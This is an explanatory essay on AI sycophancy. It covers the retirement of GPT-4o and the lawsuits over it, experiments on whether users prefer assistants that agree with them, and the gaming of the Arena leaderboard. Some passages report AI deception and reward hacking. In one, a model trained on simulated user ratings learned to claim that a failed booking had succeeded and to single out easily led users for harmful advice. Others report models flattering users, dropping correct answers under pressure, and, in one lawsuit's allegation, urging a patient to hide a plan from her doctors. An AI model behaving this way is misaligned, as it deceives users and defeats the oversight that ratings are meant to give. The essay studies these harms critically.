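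Many posts were about the decision itself. One user called being able to pick whom to talk to "a basic right that you took away", and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate and tells the child what it wants. The pattern holds in a larger collection of some 57,000 posts, which *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts by theme. Slightly more posts dealt with OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it (about 8,800) than with people's experiences of GPT-4o (about 8,500). Other themes included the length of notice, whether replacements were ready, and the limits of a provider's power to change a model people use.

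*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. If that is right, some of the protest over GPT-4o's removal was an effect of the behavior that critics objected to. This is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't justify ignoring the protesters altogether. If all gratitude is treated as a symptom of the model's tuning, no user could ever give evidence that the model had helped. A person who says that GPT-4o got them through a depression is also reporting on months of experience, which is stronger evidence than a rating of one answer. But they can't know how they would have done with a more candid model, or with a friend or a doctor.

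Vocal users also did not consistently want the same thing. In April they objected to flattery, and in August they wanted the warmer model back. These may have been different people, or people who disliked HH but liked the milder version. Neither group was a representative sample, so the protests don't establish what most users wanted.

The posts are better evidence about perceived legitimacy. Someone who wrote that OpenAI had no right to remove a model overnight was objecting to the company making that decision alone. The complaint has force whether or not GPT-4o was good for that person. A lonely user can deserve some warning before a chatbot is removed, even if talking to it every night left them worse off.

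OpenAI was also under pressure to increase usage. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and his message linked to a target for growth in daily use.

### A retirement justified by usage

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It also said that newer models now offered more personality and more control over tone, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day.

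The 0.1% figure may understate how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. Only paying subscribers could use the menu for choosing a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If "users" means everyone on ChatGPT, most of the people counted had no way to choose GPT-4o. Press reports imply about one paying subscriber for every twelve users in late 2026, and at that ratio the share among those who could choose would be nearer 1%, which is still small. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and if half of them opened it on a given day, 0.1% would be 400,000 people.

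OpenAI had a fair point that supporting an old model for few people takes effort away from the models most people use. But a count of users gives the same weight to someone who barely noticed the switch to GPT-5.2 and to someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year. It also leaves out another possible reason for retiring the model, that it was unsafe for some of the people most attached to it. The announcement did not mention that reason, although OpenAI was by then facing a series of lawsuits about it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company kept GPT-4o available to developers through its API.

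### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The plaintiffs in seven more suits, filed in November, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Castanet, *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*). OpenAI denies liability. In the Raine case, it attributed the harm at least partly to the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT (filing quoted in Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*).

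Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases be coordinated at the end of January 2026. By June there were at least 18. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that in August the judge now in charge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers. This is an early procedural step, and no court appears to have decided yet whether GPT-4o was defective.

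Courts may first have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, because product liability law generally doesn't cover services. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in the coordinated cases as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Courts may also have to decide whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing among other things that ChatGPT isn't a product.

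Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, followed by eight more states on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. Oregon sued for at least $2 billion on 17 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). OpenAI says people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, but the states' lawyers will cite the same return visits as evidence that it makes people dependent.

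The suits are poor evidence of how common harm is, because they come from people who believe they were harmed and found a lawyer, and chat logs alone can't establish whether someone would have died anyway. But they indicate that HH was a small part of the trouble. OpenAI withdrew HH in April 2025. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) describes a complaint saying that Alice Carrier, a Canadian web developer, died that July after confiding in ChatGPT about suicide over 18 months. Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, killed his mother and himself that August. If the allegations are true, the model that OpenAI restored, or a later version of it, was also dangerous to some people who kept using it.

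Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, the day before GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Her parents allege that the model drew up a plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. If she used GPT-4o, as her parents allege, OpenAI's daily count of people who still chose it would have included her on the days she used it, along with subscribers who credited it with getting them through depression.

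## Do people rate an AI higher when it serves them worse?

OpenAI's trial of HH recorded which version users liked, but not which one was better for them. Researchers have since run experiments that control how much an assistant agrees with people and try to measure both. Ratings are easy to collect, but it is much harder to show that someone who left a conversation pleased was worse off because of it, and the studies vary considerably in how well they do this.

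### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees with them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They sent about 11,600 prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other developers. Some prompts asked for personal advice and some mentioned dishonest or harmful acts. Another 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the vote had gone against the poster. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did, and they sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases.

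These rates count only answers that clearly approve or disapprove. The typical model gave such an answer to fewer than a third of the advice questions. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that other ways of counting produce the same pattern. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

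The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes in which the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the preprint, the researchers told one version of the model to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

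In the live chats, people who got the agreeing version rated its answers 9% higher for quality, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. They rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They also trusted it more, both to be capable and to be honest. The imagined disputes gave similar results.

But this is a preference for approval over condemnation. Disliking being told that your behavior is morally unacceptable doesn't show a taste for flattery. Each participant also saw only one version, so no one chose between the two. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, but say that people often read neutral replies as approval.

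Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Cheng and Lee, added a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They ran five studies with 3,075 people, again using GPT-4o. Because the model tends to agree even without instructions, they created the neutral version by having it write an answer, then used a second pass to remove any validating language. Two of the studies also included a challenging version, which questioned people's views and offered counterarguments.

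The largest of the five was a three-week trial with 1,364 adults, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants either talked to one version of the assistant 12 times about personal matters or were in a control group that got no assistant. Those with the agreeing version felt more understood than those with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. So people favor agreement even when the alternative is neutral rather than critical.

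In another of the studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, in random order and without labels, and then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The agreeing version was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. This is probably the cleanest evidence of a preference, because everyone had tried the alternatives. People who chose the agreeing version tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

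The remaining 227 of the 500 people wanted one of the other two versions. A company that releases whichever version gets the most votes would give those 227 an assistant they had just chosen against.

None of this shows how people would rate an ordinary chatbot, one without instructions to flatter them or hold back. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included one among four personas made from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. This baseline persona had no special instructions. An "objective" persona had instructions to judge claims on their merits and to disagree respectfully where appropriate. Two sycophantic personas, one mild and one strong, had instructions to support the user.

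Two hundred people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the objective persona and 4.41 for the baseline. Participants also found the objective persona less respectful than any of the others and less trustworthy than the baseline. But neither sycophantic persona scored higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

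The baseline was already very agreeable. On three sets of test questions, its answers matched the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. That may be why further flattery did not raise its ratings. The result is mildly reassuring because it suggests a limit to how much flattery people reward, but a developer's ordinary product may already be close to that limit.

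Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so the objective persona may have lost points for being blunt. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately in one of their experiments with imagined disputes. Taking people's side affected how they rated the reply's quality, but sounding like a friend rather than a machine had no clear effect. Agreement therefore seems to matter apart from tone. But a friendly greeting is not the same as tactful disagreement, and a more skillful critic might have earned higher ratings.

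### Were the flattered users worse off?

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people who talked to the agreeing version were afterward about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize, make things better or change how they behaved. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants also wrote a message to the other person. In those messages, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. The agreeing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

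Whether this amounts to worse service depends on who was in the wrong. The imagined disputes had an outside standard, since the Reddit forum had blamed the poster, but the live chats had none. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of the 800 participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and the critical version had instructions to condemn them anyway. If it talked some of them into a needless apology, part of the half-point difference reflects harm done by the critical version. The study also recorded only what people said they would do, not whether they apologized or whether the friendship recovered.

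A further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, suggests that the choice of comparison matters. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the agreeing assistant did not blame the other person more than people who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they don't show how much of the earlier effect came from flattery and how much from condemnation.

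In the three-week trial, people with the agreeing assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The result was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had planned to look at it but hadn't made it one of their main tests.

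Ibrahim and colleagues offer an explanation. People in the neutral group rated other people 0.56 points higher than the assistant on how well understood they felt. In the agreeing group, the gap was only 0.13. A statistical analysis linked the narrower gap to the lower satisfaction, as if friends and family had come to seem less impressive by comparison. The agreeing group was also closer to equally willing to take a personal problem to the assistant or to friends and family.

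Several other possible harms did not appear. Compared with the neutral group, the agreeing group spent as much time with other people, felt as well understood by them, and scored no lower on intellectual humility (the readiness to accept that one may be wrong). Emotional well-being did not differ between the three versions. The comparison for social satisfaction is with another assistant rather than with no assistant, so it can't show whether flattery lowered people's satisfaction or neutral advice raised it.

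The trial's length and design could bias the estimate either way. Three weeks is short compared with the months or years that some people spend with a chatbot. The assistant also forgot each conversation, while commercial products increasingly remember them. On the other hand, the researchers chose topics in which someone was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Uncritical support is more dangerous there than in a typical conversation.

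Naveed and Fain used more objective measures. They tested their personas on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong or different answer. They also tested general knowledge without any pressure. In a separate study, 198 people drafted two complaint emails, one to a shop about receiving the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. They got feedback on each draft from one of the personas at least twice and revised it. A language model then graded the drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which persona had helped.

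| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | General knowledge | Satisfaction relative to objective persona (5-point scale) | Average gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 53.0% | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 54.3% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

The personas had about the same knowledge, but the sycophantic ones gave up correct answers when the user objected. The strongly sycophantic persona ended with the right answer less than a tenth of the time, but people were about as satisfied with it as with the baseline.

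The people who rated their satisfaction were discussing the four-day week and similar proposals, which had no correct answer for the assistant to abandon. None of them saw it get a TruthfulQA question wrong. The study therefore shows that the persona people liked least was also the most reliable on another task. As Naveed and Fain say, it doesn't show that people would still prefer the other personas after watching them give up correct answers under pressure.

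The emails are the only part of the study that measured how much users gained, and there the sycophantic personas did no detectable harm. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the final scores were within 0.05 points of one another, and the margins of error rule out differences of much more than 0.2 points from the baseline. People with the objective persona also added about 15 words to each email, compared with 7 for people with the mildly sycophantic one, so they did more work for no measurable benefit. But a complaint about headphones is easy to write, so harder tasks could give a different result, and a language model's grades may not reflect differences that a customer-service clerk would notice.

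These experiments are better evidence that people like agreement than that agreement harms them. The harms they found are mostly small and were measured by questionnaires soon after people talked to a persona built for the study. Records of real use avoid some of these problems, but they lack the random assignment that lets an experiment distinguish cause from coincidence.

### Harm that users notice and harm that they don't

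In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and they had language models classify the conversations so that no one had to read them. They looked for three risks. The assistant might leave users with false beliefs, for example by confirming that a neighbor is spying on them. Users might hand over their moral judgments by asking it whether they are good people, or let it make personal decisions for them, such as what to text a partner and when.

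Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% (about one in 1,300) of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than the sample average. The researchers say the pattern was the same across subjects, so it isn't just a result of people rating relationship advice more generously than code.

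A risk may not lead to harm, and no one knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. What counts as a risk is also disputable. Sharma and colleagues treat firm moral verdicts that the user accepts as a warning sign, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments the better reply was often a firm moral verdict against the user. Someone who asks whether they behaved badly may reasonably want a straight answer, and the two teams would describe a good one differently.

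In conversations where the harm seemed to have happened already, ratings differed by the type of harm. Some users had sent a message the assistant had drafted, and came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values, or taken on moral judgments that weren't really theirs, had a share of thumbs-up well below average. The share was above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as an elaborate conspiracy theory. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people because of the belief.

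The low ratings are partly a product of the method. The classifier often recognized these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret taking advice are likely to click thumbs-down. Still, the low ratings are evidence that ratings work when users can see what went wrong. The method doesn't explain the high ratings for false beliefs in this way. A user who thinks the assistant has exposed a plot against him has reason to be grateful, and one typical remark was "you've opened my eyes". His thumbs-up stays in the records even if he later learns the truth.

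These results also call for caution, because a language model judged which beliefs were false from the transcript alone. More than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of human ratings, but the scale had only four levels. Even so, the contrast is what one would expect if user ratings reflect only the harms that users notice.

A harm can lower a rating only if it happens before the user rates the answer, and the user recognizes it, connects it with the answer, and still cares enough to report it. A script that crashes usually meets all of these conditions within a minute, while bad advice about a marriage may meet none of them for years.

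A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that sound advice gets 80% approval. Bad but flattering advice gets 90% from users who see nothing wrong with it and 20% from those who have discovered the problem. If a share *n* of the users have discovered it before they rate, the approval rate for the bad advice is

approval = 90% − 70% × *n*.

The bad advice scores lower than the sound advice only if *n* is more than one seventh, or about 14%, and scores higher if *n* is less than that.

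In practice, *n* will depend on the subject, but it may be small for flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants described the agreeing assistant with words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants described the critical one that way, according to the preprint. If people can't tell flattery from a fair assessment, they have no reason to rate the flattery lower.

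In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave participants the same reply but told some that a person had written it and the rest that it came from an AI. People rated the reply lower when they were told it came from an AI, but it swayed their judgment just as much.

The harms that ratings miss may also be the more common ones. In the week from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it, and most people who regret a text message have no reason to do that.

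### What happens when developers train on ratings?

If users reward some harmful answers, a model that learns from their ratings should produce more such answers. OpenAI believes something like this contributed to the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The suspicion predates that update. In 2023, Sharma and another group of colleagues analyzed the human comparisons that developers use to train preference models. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, answers that agree with the user can win such comparisons even when they are no more truthful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say more cautiously that the 2023 work provides some evidence that training on human feedback contributes to sycophancy.

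Williams and colleagues tested the effect of user ratings directly by having a small language model talk to other language models, which played users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the model to give more of the kind of answer that earned approval, and repeated the cycle. The model's developer had already trained it for safety, and at first it behaved well in most settings. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users' harmful plans when that earned approval and to agree with their political views, however extreme.

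In one setting, the user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and only the model could see the error message. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the failure. Over several rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real traveler would not discover that the booking was missing until they got to the airport, long after they had given the model a thumbs-up.

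In another set of experiments, as few as 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognize them from hints in their descriptions, such as signs of being easily led, and still gave everyone else suitable advice. A developer watching the average approval rate would have had no warning, because pleasing the 2% could only raise it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual either. The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler versions of the same behavior.

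This shows that the problem can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. The researchers picked situations in which they expected trouble, and they concede that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic. Their model was also far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots. But the argument still holds if only a few people behave like the simulated users, as long as the model can identify them.

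Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback is still central to commercial training, but that developers now often add training text based on written principles for how a model should behave. They therefore tested whether a standard preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, has the same weakness as raw ratings.

Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a risky answer, for instance because the user wanted someone else to make a moral decision for them. The test used the 360 that seemed most likely to get one. For each of these, another Claude model wrote 32 answers, and Opus 4.5 labeled every one as risky or not. Giving the user a direct verdict counted as risky, but turning the question back to the user's own values did not. The preference model then selected the answer it scored highest out of *N*. Its scores influence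 the result more as *N* grows, so this "best-of-*N*" test can substitute for training and takes less compute.

Suppose a preference model picks the highest-scoring of *N* sampled answers to a prompt, and each answer independently has probability *p* of being risky. If risk doesn't affect the scores, the model picks a risky answer with probability *p*, whatever *N* is. If safe answers always score higher, it picks a risky one only when all *N* are risky, which has probability *p*^*N*. If risky answers always score higher, it picks one whenever at least one of the *N* is risky, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 50% and *N* is 4, these probabilities are 50%, about 6% and about 94%.

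With the standard preference model, as with the indifferent one, the share of risky answers changed little as *N* grew. This is better than one would expect from the thumbs ratings, since a model that simply matched users' taste should have raised the share. The honesty and harmlessness in its training may have offset some of what users like, but the test can't establish that.

The test has weaknesses. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers admit the labels were noisy. Some answers were labeled differently for no apparent reason, and others because one added a phrase such as "but you know best" to identical advice. The researchers say the true effect may therefore be smaller than the one they measured. Picking the best of 32 answers also leaves the assistant unchanged, whereas real training changes it over many rounds and may lead it to give answers it would hardly ever have written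 before. That was how the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to lie about bookings.

A preference model that favors neither safer nor riskier answers also offers no protection. If an assistant already gives risky answers to some users, training it against this model would leave the problem roughly unchanged. Safer answers were often among the 32 answers, but the preference model selected them about as often as chance would predict.

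## What does a preference leaderboard measure?

Companies keep their trials on users and most of their preference models private. The best-known public source of similar data is Arena, a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), and later shortened its name from LMArena to Arena.

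Developers often quote a model's Arena rank when they release it. A high rank shows that voters preferred the model's answers to those of its rivals. Whether it also shows that the model serves people well depends on who votes, what they can judge before they vote, and how hard developers have worked to win their votes.

### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers without the names of the models that wrote them. The visitor can then vote for one of the answers, call it a tie, or mark both as bad.

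Arena could simply count each model's wins, but that would favor models that had faced weak opponents. It instead rates them with the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical method behind preference models, which takes the strength of opponents into account. On Arena's scale, if model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the chance that A wins a vote between them is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

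For a 100-point lead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56 of the votes, or about 64%. The formula can also be turned around to give the lead that a share of votes implies:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one writes in a style that wins 55% of the votes between them. Since 0.55/0.45 is about 1.22, that style gives it a lead of about 35 points.

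| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Even with a 100-point lead, then, a model loses more than a third of its votes against the lower-rated one.

The ratings are also relative. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a much smaller leaderboard that uses Arena's method and fixes the average rating at 1,000. A model's rating can therefore fall just because better models are added. And if every developer made its models more flattering to the same degree, the ratings might not change.

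### Who votes, and on what?

Arena's voters decide for themselves whether to visit the site, what to ask and whether to vote, so they are not a random sample of the public. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though visitors can also chat with a single model, which gives them nothing to compare.

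*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that Arena's published data do not identify voters and that one person may have voted many times. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people voted.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025), the most detailed critique of the site, analyzed data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. The researchers say the site's users lean toward software developers, which may explain the many puzzles and math problems. In one set of 33,000 conversations that Arena released, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The site also capped prompts at 12,000 characters, so users couldn't paste in a long contract and ask what it meant.

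A single ranking can mislead people whose needs differ from those of most voters. In a hypothetical example, English speakers cast 80% of the votes between two models and prefer A 65% of the time. Korean speakers cast the other 20% and prefer B 90% of the time. A wins 54% of all votes and scores 28 points higher. A Korean speaker who follows the ranking will use A, even though Korean speakers prefer its answers only 10% of the time.

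Arena publishes separate rankings for many languages and tasks, which helps. When it added categories for web development in May 2026, it said that "aggregated leaderboards obscure key performance differences". *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) applies voting theory to the problem, treating the models at the top of a ranking like an elected committee. The committee is unstable if a large enough group of voters would all prefer the same excluded model to every member.

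The mix of prompts also changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. This matters because Arena retires old models, and the votes they received under earlier conditions still affect every model's rating. In a simulation with four models, the researchers gradually switched the prompts from one kind of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. When they retired D halfway through, the final order of the models changed completely.

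Voters usually judge an answer after one or a few exchanges, before they have acted on it, so their votes, like thumbs-up clicks, don't reflect later harm. In November 2025 Arena introduced a category for expert-level problems from real work. This should help if people who bring such problems can also recognize a good solution, but someone with no idea of the answer may equally ask a difficult question.

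*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. It offers no measurements of its own. The claim is probably right for answers that voters can't check on the spot, but it goes too far for those they can, such as a spreadsheet formula.

### Can Arena subtract style?

Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. Arena tries to correct for this with a method called style control, which has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. It adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With a single feature, such as length, the formula becomes

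P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + γ(s_A − s_B))/400)),

where s_A and s_B are the lengths of the two answers and γ is the number of points that each extra unit of length is worth. Arena estimates γ from the votes at the same time as the ratings. It can separate the two because a model doesn't always write at the same length. If models tend to do better in the votes where they happened to write more, the method attributes that part of their success to length.

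Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which implies a lead of 70 points. If A's answers are usually longer, and the extra length is worth an estimated 35 points based on all the votes, style control reduces A's lead to about 35 points.

Style control can overcorrect. An answer may be longer because it mentions a side effect that the other answer left out. A voter who prefers it for that reason is responding to its content, but style control would still count some of that vote as a preference for length.

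Correcting a leaderboard for style can also miss a lot, because it removes only the effects of features that someone has measured. In experiments, people favored assistants that agreed with them, and counting words or headings doesn't measure agreement. Correcting for agreement would be harder than correcting for length, because distinguishing flattery from warranted agreement requires knowing whether the visitor was right.

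### Testing many versions and publishing one

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 such variants in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had 10 active between January and March. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

A developer can raise its published rating through luck alone by entering several identical copies of a model and publishing only the highest result. Each rating contains some random error because it rests on a limited number of votes, so the highest of several will on average be too high. If the errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 10 points, the best of ten copies will average about 15 points above the true rating.

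Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which variants' scores were scattered around 1,200 points. In their summary of findings, they report that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text they report that testing 20 raised it by about 50. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, because on average the best of 20 can't be lower than the best of 10.

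Arena's organizers replied that the critics had chosen the amount of scatter arbitrarily, so the result had nothing to do with the real site. This is a good objection to the 100-point figure. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the random error in a typical Arena rating. The organizers estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks toward zero as new visitors vote.

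Arena's estimate is close to what luck alone should produce. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a typical error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical copies would be rated about 14 points too high. But variants usually aren't identical, and the estimate leaves out what a developer gains by finding the one voters actually like best.

Singh and colleagues also tested both situations on the live site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The organizers replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but the critics' complaint was that a developer could choose the higher score and gain several places from noise.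 Collecting new votes after release answers that complaint better, if Arena waits for them before treating the rank as settled.

The organizers also argue that any lasting gain must come from real improvements, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. A variant that keeps winning after thousands of new votes is better at winning votes. But it may win them by being more accurate or by being more pleasant to read, and new votes from similar people won't show which.

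Another experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that performance on Arena prompts and general knowledge don't always improve together. They trained three versions of a small model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, and tested its general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

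| Share of training from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena-Hard without adding any general knowledge. The organizers pointed out that a language model had judged the Arena-Hard answers, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. The trained versions may also have given clearer explanations, a real benefit that MMLU doesn't measure. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without gaining general knowledge.

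The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few companies knew they could test many variants, and they found no private tests by academic labs. The organizers say that they published their policy in March 2024, that it was open to any developer, and that they helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Equal access would make the competition fairer, but every developer would be choosing variants that win votes.

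### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score for one of the models, Maverick. But the version on Arena, labeled "experimental", differed from the one people could download.

The organizers said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could see what voters had rewarded. They also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened their rules.

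This could happen without any false votes. The score correctly recorded visitors' preference for the experimental version's answers, but it was a mistake to treat that score as evidence about a different model.

Meta may have had ordinary reasons for not releasing the version that voters liked, such as cost or weaker performance at coding. But a company that tunes one version for votes and gives the public another apparently does not think that winning votes is the same as being a good product.

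### How easily can the order change?

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested how far dishonest participants could raise a model's rank. Using about 100,000 published Arena votes on 55 models, they examined the effects of voting insincerely, choosing prompts to suit one model, and adding models to the field. Each method could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining methods could raise a model by as many as 45. Manipulating less than 2% of the votes was enough to raise a model by two or three places.

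These methods work partly because a model's rank depends on the other models on the leaderboard. Bradley-Terry ratings order models in much the same way as the Borda count, an election method that scores candidates by how many rivals each voter ranks below them. If one model's score falls, another can overtake it without winning any more comparisons. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count is open to manipulation for this reason.

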